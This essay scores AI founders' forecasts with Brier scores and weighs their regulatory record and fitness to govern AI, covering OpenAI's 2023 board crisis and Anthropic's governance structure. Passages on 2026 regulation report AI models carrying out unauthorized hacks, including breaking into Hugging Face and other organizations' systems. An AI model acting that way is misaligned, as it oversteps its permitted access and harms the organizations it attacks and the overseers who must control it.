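A forecaster graded by Brier score, where lower is better, can't expect to improve his score by exaggerating. If he believes something is 70% likely, his expected score is 0.21 if he says so and 0.30 if he calls it certain. But a founder who is raising money can benefit in other ways from sounding certain.

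A Brier score requires a probability, a deadline and a clear definition of the event, and most founders' statements lack at least one of these. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". Readers have to decide what probability he meant, and the score depends largely on their choice. Suppose "decades" means at least 20 years. If "probably" means 70%, the forecast will score 0.09 if the technology has not arrived by 2035 and 0.49 if it has. If "probably" means 90%, those scores become 0.01 and 0.81.

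Altman was even less specific in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the first half of the same blog post, where he said it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. Arrival in either 2025 or 2115 would have been consistent with that. He may have been honest about not knowing, but a forecast that allows for almost any date isn't evidence of good judgement if one of those dates turns out to be right.

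Altman predicted how AI would develop better than he predicted when. He thought that a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to succeed than a lone inventor, and that US companies would probably be involved. He suggested that creativity might emerge from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power", and he called unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabeled data, a weak point that was probably critical. Today's language models get most of their ability from that kind of learning and a lot of computing power. Altman didn't attach probabilities to these remarks, and some of the ideas may have come from people who read his drafts, but they were good guesses for early 2015.

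### Legg's dates for human-level AI

Shane Legg gave specific dates for human-level AI before he had a company to promote. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg (2009) said that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. His more precise estimate still had 2025 as the most likely year, with an average of 2028 and 90% confidence that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe.

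Of the three dates in the interview, only 2018 has passed. Human-level AI had not arrived by that year, so the 10% forecast scores 0.01. The 50% forecast for 2028 will score 0.25 whether or not it has arrived by then.

Legg also described his beliefs in 2011 as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. With his figures, this curve implies roughly a 40% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2025. Legg evidently doesn't think it arrived by then. In a December 2025 interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, will arrive by 2028. His 40% forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.16, while a skeptic's 2% forecast would have a squared error of almost zero.

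On the questions settled so far, the skeptic beats Legg. But the Brier score treats a forecast three years early the same as one three centuries early. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, 738 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of about 2059 for high-level machine intelligence. Legg's date of 2028 was three decades earlier, and he had settled on it 13 years before the survey. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, he will have been far more accurate than most of his profession.

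Legg may still have been too confident. Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, commented under the 2009 post that people with similar knowledge disagreed widely, so a 90% range of only 18 years needed a good explanation. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that he had quite likely picked them selectively. When Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who strongly disagreed, Legg dismissed cognitive science as unlikely to help, though he said he hadn't had much exposure to it. He deserves credit for acknowledging the bias in his sample, though leaving his range unchanged counts against him.

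Two of his smaller forecasts were easier to check. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The 2020 record on LINPACK, the standard speed test he was using, was 0.44 × 10^18, and a machine first passed 10^18 in 2022. He had expected speeds to grow nearly 600-fold in a decade, but they grew about 250-fold. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Gato, a 2022 system that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, came close about two and a half years late, though it could not process sound.

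Legg's own company, DeepMind, built Gato and so helped bring his forecast closer to coming true. When a founder spends years and billions of dollars producing what he predicted, his success shows ability and determination as well as foresight.

### Musk's and Amodei's forecasts

In May 2022, the year before he founded xAI, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would arrive by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't, and Musk didn't take the bet. The forecast is still open and looks much more plausible than it did then.

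Musk's short-term forecasts have been worse. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Neither happened. Since he was too early about cars as well as AI, the most likely explanation is that he is generally too optimistic about dates.

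Amodei's best-documented forecasts come from after he founded Anthropic, so they can't show how much his early writing revealed about his judgement, but comparing two of them shows how wording affects whether a forecast can be scored. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second forecast almost impossible to score.

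Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked Amodei's first claim seven months later, charitably reading it as about Anthropic alone. AI wrote about 90% of the code that engineers added to shared projects on some teams, but closer to 50% across the company. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's words as giving the milestone about a 65% chance within six months, which would score 0.42. It estimated that the milestone would take nine to 15 months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was wrong mainly about the date.

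Amodei's later comments are more troubling. He told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held "on many teams" when Benioff pressed him. Journalists reported the first statement. Redwood Research was more concerned about his failure to admit a mistake than about the mistake itself, because Anthropic's safety plans depend partly on the public trusting what the company says about its models. But Amodei corrected himself in the same conversation, and his original wording was more careful than many people remember.

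An earlier forecast by Amodei was more accurate. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be "kind of human level". According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei began by saying that it depended on the thresholds. He thought a model that seemed like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. That was about right for written conversation.

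The table applies the Brier score to forecasts that have a deadline. The probabilities for Musk and Altman are only one reading of "probably".

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI by 2018 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI by the end of 2025 | About 40%, from his curve | No | 0.16 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | About 65%, as Redwood Research read it | No | 0.42 |
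| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 70%, for "probably" | No | 0.49 |
| Altman, 2015: no superhuman machine intelligence before 2035 | 70%, for "probably" | Open | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The scores don't rank the four men, because some questions were harder than others and nobody can measure a person's judgement from one or two forecasts.

### Skill, luck and an interest in optimism

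In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

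Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. If the solution holds up, his forecast will score 0.86, worse than any in the table. Eric Schmidt had predicted in July 2025 that such a breakthrough would come, and Marcus had called the idea "pure fantasy".

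Pessimistic forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Perhaps people could forecast one year ahead reasonably well but did not expect such fast progress to continue.

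The AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd. By August 2026 it had counted four of five settled forecasts as misses, including one each by Musk, Amodei and Altman. (Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.) But the site tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are presumably bolder than average, and it counts a forecast that comes true four months late as a miss, whereas Todd would count it as close to a success. A delay like that matters less to someone deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI than to someone investing on a founder's schedule.

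If AI progresses quickly, everyone who predicted fast progress looks wise, including those who would have predicted it whatever the evidence. Suppose a founder gives every milestone an 80% chance of arriving on time and a critic gives every milestone 20%. In a fast period, when 70% of milestones arrive on time, the founder's average Brier score is 0.22 and the critic's is 0.46, where lower is better. In a slow period, when 30% arrive on time, the scores are reversed. Neither knows which milestones will arrive on time. A skilled forecaster gives higher probabilities to the ones that do, and so scores well in both periods.

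By that standard the leaders' recent record is weak evidence of skill. They made their forecasts about the same technology in the same few years, so ten correct ones are closer to one success than to ten. They also see unreleased models, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy came from judgement and how much from having better information than outsiders. And they benefit from being optimistic, because forecasts of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. That interest pushed them toward the truth this time, but they would probably have said something similar even if progress had been about to slow down.

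Legg's 2009 forecast avoids most of these problems. He had no AI company or unreleased models, and he says that researchers working on AGI at the time hid it because they feared colleagues would think them cranks. If his date proves about right, it will be better evidence of judgement than anything a chief executive predicted in 2025, though it will still be only one success.

### Altman's five proposals of 2015

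Policy positions are harder to score than forecasts, because usually no single event settles whether a proposal was wise. A reader can still ask whether the reasons for it were good and whether the founder kept to it once it went against their interests.

Altman began the 2015 post by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second half, he proposed that regulation should do five things:

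1. Watch progress. Governments would look for groups that were training such a system or using one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do without revealing how they worked.
2. Require safeguards against accidents. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from the internet, get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
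3. Require the first such system to follow built-in rules. It could not harm humanity directly or indirectly, and it could detect rival systems but otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research by groups that complied, especially on safety.
5. Develop a long-term plan for living alongside such systems, perhaps by merging with them.

He wanted a new agency to do this because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He argued that most companies would comply because investors and large firms don't want to break major laws. He also answered the objection that regulation would let other countries take the lead, saying that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the huge head start of US companies.

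The first two proposals resemble rules that legislatures later debated, which is to Altman's credit. He conceded that nobody knew how to carry out the third. But his support for regulation in 2015 reveals little about him, because he was president of Y Combinator, not of an AI laboratory, and the rules would hardly have restricted him. Alarm about AI was also in the news, and VentureBeat noted on the day of the second post that it followed recent comments by Musk and Bill Gates.

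### What Altman supported later

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman made a stronger proposal to a US Senate committee, calling for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw a license, along with safety standards and independent audits. That month he also signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

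OpenAI acted differently when specific laws came up. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm, as long as it had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

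OpenAI's position changed again in the summer of 2026, after its models carried out unauthorized hacks. In August it supported SB 53, a California law already in force that makes AI companies publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model. It also asked for the law to cover monitoring during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). In September Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The reason given in KJLH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* was that capabilities should not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring".

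In October Altman explained how he differed from Amodei. He said the world should accept "bounded risks" that people understand, such as some scams and hacks, in exchange for AI's benefits, but should not accept catastrophic ones. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reported that he called the voluntary White House accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed. Amodei wants a regulator, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse a model's release. Altman had asked for a very similar regulator in 2023.

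### Three explanations for a change of position

A founder may change his position because he has learned something new, because his interests have changed, or because he never meant what he said. Different evidence supports each explanation:

| Evidence | New information | New interests | Never sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time | He names the fact that changed his mind and admits his old view | He gives general reasons and doesn't mention his old view | He gives different reasons to different audiences |
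| Timing | He changes soon after the fact emerges, and so do people with nothing to gain | He changes soon after his job, funding or political surroundings do | He worked against the position while he was defending it |
| Costs | He accepts costs that his rivals avoid | The costs fall mostly on his rivals | He avoids the costs both before and after |
| Private messages | He expresses the same doubts in private | He discusses money or competition | He admits that he doesn't believe it |

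New information could explain part of Altman's change between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, and at the May hearing Altman told senators that the US lead was not large. In 2015 he had defended regulation on the grounds that the lead was huge, so if he no longer believed that, it made sense to reconsider regulation.

But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before that model came out. By then it had a valuable product to protect, and in 2025 it also faced a new administration that disliked AI regulation, so new interests explain the timing better. OpenAI's earlier lobbying raises doubts about Altman's sincerity but doesn't settle the matter. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been trying to soften the European law since 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for licenses. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose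 models were not in themselves high-risk, and a person can hold that view and still want licenses for much more powerful systems.

The 2026 change followed real events. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a modest sacrifice made under public pressure. Supporting a law that was already in force required almost nothing more of the company. Asking for monitoring during development would have added to OpenAI's duties, but also to its competitors'. Private messages from that summer would help show how much weight Altman gave to each consideration. His 2022 email to the board about making it harder for rivals to get funding shows that competition was at least part of his thinking about safety and openness.

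### The critics' case against Altman

Platformer made the case against Altman in April 2026, after the firebomb attack on his home. Altman had asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and said that AI should be subject to the democratic process. The columnist replied that Altman had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human existence, and that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn". The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check his facts, but the lobbying he describes did take place. *MIT Technology Review* had argued in December 2025 that Altman changes his message to suit his needs.

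The best defence of Altman is that his basic view has hardly changed. In 2015 he called AI a mortal threat and wanted rules for the worst cases, but he also thought technology in general was over-regulated and asked for "minimal drag on innovation". His October 2026 distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks is consistent with those positions. He can oppose a particular bill without opposing all regulation, and he could ask for calm just after his house was attacked without giving up his warnings. Platformer itself accepted that the chief executives had been honest about the dangers.

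This is a good defense of Altman's warnings but a poor one of his record on regulation. He asked for licensing in 2023 and called prior approval disastrous in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with one steady view unless he explains what changed. He has mostly supported rules in general and resisted those about to bind OpenAI. This doesn't prove he was lying in 2015, but it means a board or legislature should expect his support to weaken as a rule gets closer to taking effect, and should ask him to commit to specific terms in advance.

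### Musk's call for a pause

Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in 2017 he urged US governors to regulate it before something went wrong. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced his own laboratory, xAI, that July. He said he would pause AI if he could, but since a pause didn't seem realistic, he would try to build it well.

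Musk registered xAI in Nevada on March 9, about two weeks before the date on the letter, so he was already preparing to compete with OpenAI when he asked it to stop. His interests explain at least the timing better than new information about the letter's failure does. He probably did fear AI, since he told Altman much the same in private in 2015.

In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a bill that would have covered the largest models of both xAI and OpenAI. His support is some evidence of sincerity, because the bill could have slowed his own company, but it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. This did not reverse Musk's position, because his warnings had been about catastrophe.

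### Amodei and Anthropic's commitments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. In May 2025, shortly before it released its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard's protection against theft by its own employees. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, told *Time* that Anthropic stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

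Kaplan's reason is serious, but rivals were already racing in 2023, and a promise to stop alone has value mainly when others don't stop. Anthropic could fairly say that it had hoped governments or rivals would adopt similar rules and had learned that they wouldn't. But by then it also had far more revenue to lose, and it changed both commitments when keeping them was about to become expensive.

Redwood Research had already described a related pattern in 2025, in which Anthropic's leaders left misconceptions that suited them uncorrected, although some of them knew better. One was the belief, common among employees, that the policy would keep Anthropic from imposing large risks. If that is right, some leaders saw the commitment as weaker than their staff did, and part of the 2026 change was to the wording. This is one outside group's account, and Anthropic's internal messages from 2023 would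 be better evidence.

Amodei has moved in the opposite direction on government regulation. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove a new regulatory body from SB 1047 and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred, and it gave the amended bill only cautious support. By 2026 Amodei wanted a regulator with the power to block releases, and in September he called for a global slowdown. That month Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, so he had new information about what they could do. But Anthropic was also among the leading AI companies by then, and it could gain from a slowdown that preserved its position.

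Amodei made a real sacrifice when he refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, which makes it harder to dismiss his positions as merely strategic. But that dispute was over military uses of AI, and it showed that he would defy a government. It didn't show whether he would obey the regulator he has proposed. The first real test of his support will come if such a body decides to block an Anthropic model.

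## From character to fitness to govern AI

A founder may sincerely want a regulator and still fight its first order against his own company. His response will depend on his character, what he would lose by complying, and whether anyone can force him to comply. Judging his fitness therefore requires first identifying the duties of the office, then asking what kind of evidence bears on each.

### Five duties

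| Duty | What early writing could show | What only conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Telling overseers the truth | What the writer counts as a lie | Whether he gives directors bad news they haven't asked for |
| Accepting correction | Whether he fixes mistakes that readers point out | Whether he obeys someone with the power to stop him |
| Managing conflicts of interest | Whether he sees that private gain can distort a decision | Whether he discloses his interests and stays out of decisions that affect them |
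| Deciding on releases under uncertainty | How he estimates risks and what safeguards he proposes | Whether he holds a model back when a rival is about to release one |
| Giving up power when required | Whether he favored limits on people in such a position | Whether he leaves when told to |

Brockman's journal is evidence about his standards, because it shows that in 2017 he thought promising Musk a non-profit and switching three months later would make the promise a lie. It doesn't settle whether he would volunteer bad news to a board. Directors learn much of what they know about a company from its chief executive, who can mislead them just by leaving something out. An essay doesn't show such an omission, so finding one requires comparing what the executive told the directors with what the executive knew at the time.

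Altman clarified his December 2017 blog post two days after publishing it, so readers could get him to revise his wording. But they had no power over him, and the revision caused him only a little embarrassment. A regulator's order to withdraw a model, by contrast, could cost a company billions of dollars.

Conflicts of interest are hard to foresee from early writing because most of the interests didn't exist when it was written. Altman's 2018 remark that he liked being "completely unconflicted" shows he recognized the problem, but how he dealt with a real conflict is better evidence. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to license content from Reddit, a company in which Altman held shares. OpenAI disclosed his stake and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

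Decisions about releasing a model depend on judgement, but also on who would bear the harm. If a release has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* and would bring benefits *B*, it is worthwhile for society when

*p* × *H* < *B*

Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but carry a 2% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company should hold the model back. But if the company would collect the whole benefit and pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it can expect to profit from the release. A founder's old forecasts may show how well he estimates the probability of harm, but not how much weight he gives to harm that other people would suffer.

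Even a senior job at a laboratory may provide little evidence of how someone would decide when to release models. Amodei led OpenAI's GPT-3 project, which had 50 to 60% of the company's computing power, but Big Technology reports that he did not control decisions about when to release models. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI today, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision after an internal group has assessed the risks.

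Musk has faced an official demand to give up power. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors with a tweet about taking Tesla private. He settled, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, though he stayed on as chief executive and later fought another part of the settlement in court. A reader of his 2017 emails could see that he wanted control of OpenAI, but could not have predicted from them that he would step down as Tesla's chairman a year later. His stepping down may be better evidence of the commission's power to enforce a settlement than of his character.

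### What research on chief executives has found

Management researchers have studied whether chief executives' traits affect how their companies behave. Chatterjee and Hambrick, in *It's All about Me* (2007), examined narcissism among 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Narcissism in this research means "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self" together with a craving for success and admiration, a definition quoted by Junge et al. (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*. Chatterjee and Hambrick measured it without giving anyone a questionnaire, using four signs:

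- how prominently the chief executive's photograph appeared in the annual report
- how prominently the company's press releases featured him or her
- how often he or she used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- how much he or she earned compared with the next-highest-paid executive

Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme and irregular results. According to *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), a press report on the research, the two researchers compared narcissism scores with the companies' later actions. That makes it less likely that the acquisitions caused the narcissism. But a board that wants drastic change may choose a showy leader to carry it out, so some of the boldness may have come from the board.

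The study gives little support for diagnosing a founder from his student writing. Only one of the four signs involves the leader's own words, and those come from interviews he gave while in office. The other three, including his photograph in the annual report, can be measured only when he runs a company.

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) argued in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* that leaders normally become bolder after success and more timid after failure. They predicted that highly narcissistic leaders would respond little to objective measures of their performance, but that media praise would embolden them more than other leaders. Such a leader would be dangerous at an AI laboratory, where bad test results should influence decisions more than favorable press.

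INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school INSEAD, describes a study of 300 large public companies between 1997 and 2006. Directors often sit on several boards and bring ideas from one company to another. The more narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked, and were less influenced by strategies their directors had seen elsewhere. Highly narcissistic leaders sometimes seemed to do the opposite of what other directors had experienced. This finding is the most relevant to accepting correction, although ignoring a director's business experience is not the same as defying a safety order. The study also used Chatterjee and Hambrick's approach to measuring narcissism, so any flaw in that approach would affect both studies.

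None of this research measures fitness to govern. In the 2007 study, Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies with narcissistic leaders had big wins or big losses but performed no better or worse overall than others. Investors who own shares in many companies can accept big losses if big wins make up for them, but a person harmed by a badly tested model gets nothing from another company's success.

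Good average returns wouldn't establish that founders are fit to govern AI either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares, which usually lets founders keep control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. An investor may reasonably prefer the first kind, but the figures don't show whether the founders told their directors the truth. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, ten months before it collapsed.

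### How bank regulators judge directors

European bank supervisors have to decide whether individuals are fit to run institutions that could harm the public. JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments* lists the ECB's five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and the suitability of the board as a whole. The ECB also interviews candidates.

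The European Union's securities and banking authorities, ESMA and EBA (2026), set out the evidence in more detail in draft guidelines published for consultation in February. They presume that a director is honest and of good repute unless there are "objective and demonstrable grounds" to think otherwise. Those grounds include convictions, current prosecutions and investigations, findings by regulators, bankruptcies, lost licenses and the reasons for any dismissal from a position of trust. Supervisors also consider whether the person has been open with the authorities, and they can consider credible reports from whistleblowers. They weigh how serious an offense or regulator's action was, how long ago it happened, what the person has done since and how relevant it is to the job, and they can consider the combined effect of minor incidents.

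A supervisor applying the draft to AI founders would look mostly at their conduct in office. Altman would have to explain why OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. The supervisor would ask Musk about the Tesla settlement, Zuckerberg about Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, and Amodei about Anthropic's use of pirated books, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025. None of these matters would automatically disqualify anyone.

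Early writing would play a small part. The draft lets supervisors consider any other credible evidence that a person "acts in a manner" below high standards of conduct. Zuckerberg's offer to share students' data might qualify, since he was proposing to do something with information people had entrusted to him. Bankman-Fried's views on Shakespeare and Altman's remark about founders and religion would not.

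The EU's securities and banking regulators, ESMA and EBA, call independence of mind "a pattern of behaviour", which directors show mainly in board discussions and decisions. They distinguish it from having no ties to the company, because a director without ties may still lack the skill or nerve to challenge a chief executive. An essay praising independent thought is therefore poor evidence of independence of mind, but minutes that record someone objecting to a plan his colleagues favored would be good evidence.

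The guidelines also require a board's members to understand the business and its risks collectively, and those who supervise the executives to be able to challenge them effectively. ESMA and EBA say that some of the excessive risk-taking that led financial firms to fail happened because boards did not challenge executives effectively. People who judge founders by their essays rarely consider the board as a whole, because they are looking at one person.

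At FTX, a test of the board would have been more useful than a test of Sam Bankman-Fried himself. In 2021 he had no convictions, bankruptcies or dismissals, so he would probably have passed a test of reputation. But John Ray, who took charge of FTX in its bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" and that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. A supervisor could have discovered this without studying Bankman-Fried's views on utilitarianism.

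Supervisors also make mistakes. In 2010 Britain's financial regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital. The presumption of good repute is reasonable for banks partly because supervisors keep monitoring them and can remove directors who prove unsuitable. AI companies have no comparable supervisor, so giving their leaders the same benefit of the doubt would be riskier.

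### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever made the decision. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow him. On November 21 OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

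The directors gave few details at the time. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI has said that he held the fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. Even so, a chief executive should tell directors about such ownership when they are relying on his independence.

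In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI reported that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the dismissal. The old board had acted within its broad discretion, according to the summary, but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI also reported that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

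Both sides can find support in this summary. The lawyers concluded that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he lacked candor. The summary doesn't reveal whether they were right. A board may have good grounds for dismissing someone without being obliged to do it, so "did not mandate removal" doesn't mean that Altman was honest.

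OpenAI also reported that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with Toner's examples. A bank supervisor assessing Altman would presumably ask to see it.

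### Did early writing predict any of this?

Altman's early blog contained no real warning that a board would accuse him of a lack of candor. He was writing advice for strangers and didn't have to report to anyone. His exchanges with Musk during the 2017 negotiations are more relevant because they involve what he told someone with power over OpenAI's money. But they became public only through the dispute with Musk, after the board had dismissed Altman, so nobody could have used them to predict the dismissal.

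The reversal of Altman's firing is slightly easier to connect with his writing. In *How To Be Successful* (2019), he advised readers to build a reputation for taking care of the people who work with them and to be "overly generous with sharing the upside". Four years later his employees stood by him, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the company surviving. In 2019 the advice was sensible, many investors would have given it, and it offered no reason to expect a revolt against a board. It can easily seem prophetic to a reader who knows what happened later.

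Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, made the best early prediction about Altman. He wrote in 2008 that you could drop Altman on an island full of cannibals and return in five years to find him king. Graham based this on knowing Altman well, not on reading his writing. The prediction fits Altman's return to OpenAI rather well. But Graham was praising Altman's ability to get through hard times, which is useful to honest and dishonest leaders alike.

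OpenAI's structure was a better guide to the crisis than any of these texts. The non-profit's directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and on staff who could leave. Anyone who knew this could have foreseen that a board without the support of investors and employees would struggle to uphold the dismissal of any chief executive.

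### Good people or good rules?

In June 2023, five months before his dismissal, Altman told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that no one person should be trusted with AI. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." This is the basic argument for institutions, that a good rule protects the public even when the public has misjudged the person in charge. If safety depends on that person's virtue, the public has to identify virtuous people in advance and hope they stay that way.

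Amodei's agreement with Bankman-Fried provided only non-voting shares and no board seat. These restrictions protected Anthropic even though Amodei hadn't foreseen anything as bad as the fraud. After FTX went bankrupt, its bankruptcy managers sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Shares with full voting rights would have given first Bankman-Fried and then the bankruptcy managers a say in Anthropic. If Bankman-Fried had been honest, the restrictions would have done little harm.

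An invented calculation shows why a better rule can be worth more than better information about a founder:

risk = chance that he tries to override a check × chance that the check fails

Suppose that 20% of founders would try to resist oversight, and that the check fails 30% of the time when they do. The risk is then 6%. In the earlier example, founders who had not written a boastful essay had a 14% chance of resisting oversight, rather than 20%. Picking one of them would reduce the risk to about 4%. Halving the check's failure rate instead, without screening founders by their essays, would reduce it to 3%.

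The calculation assumes that the check works equally well against everyone. But founders often help to design the checks and choose the people who operate them, and those who mean to resist oversight have the most reason to weaken them. If the check fails 60% of the time against such founders, the risk is 12%, twice the original figure. This is the main argument for paying attention to individuals, because some people run institutions and others can get around them. OpenAI's directors used their power to fire Altman, which he had called important, but they lost the dispute within four days.

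Anthropic's arrangements rely on both people and rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic warns that public shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

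The founders' share has some limits. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amodei therefore can't control it alone, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg each have a majority of the votes at their companies. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This is evidence of generosity, but it doesn't show that they are willing to give up power, because the share carries votes and no money, so they can keep control after giving the equity away.

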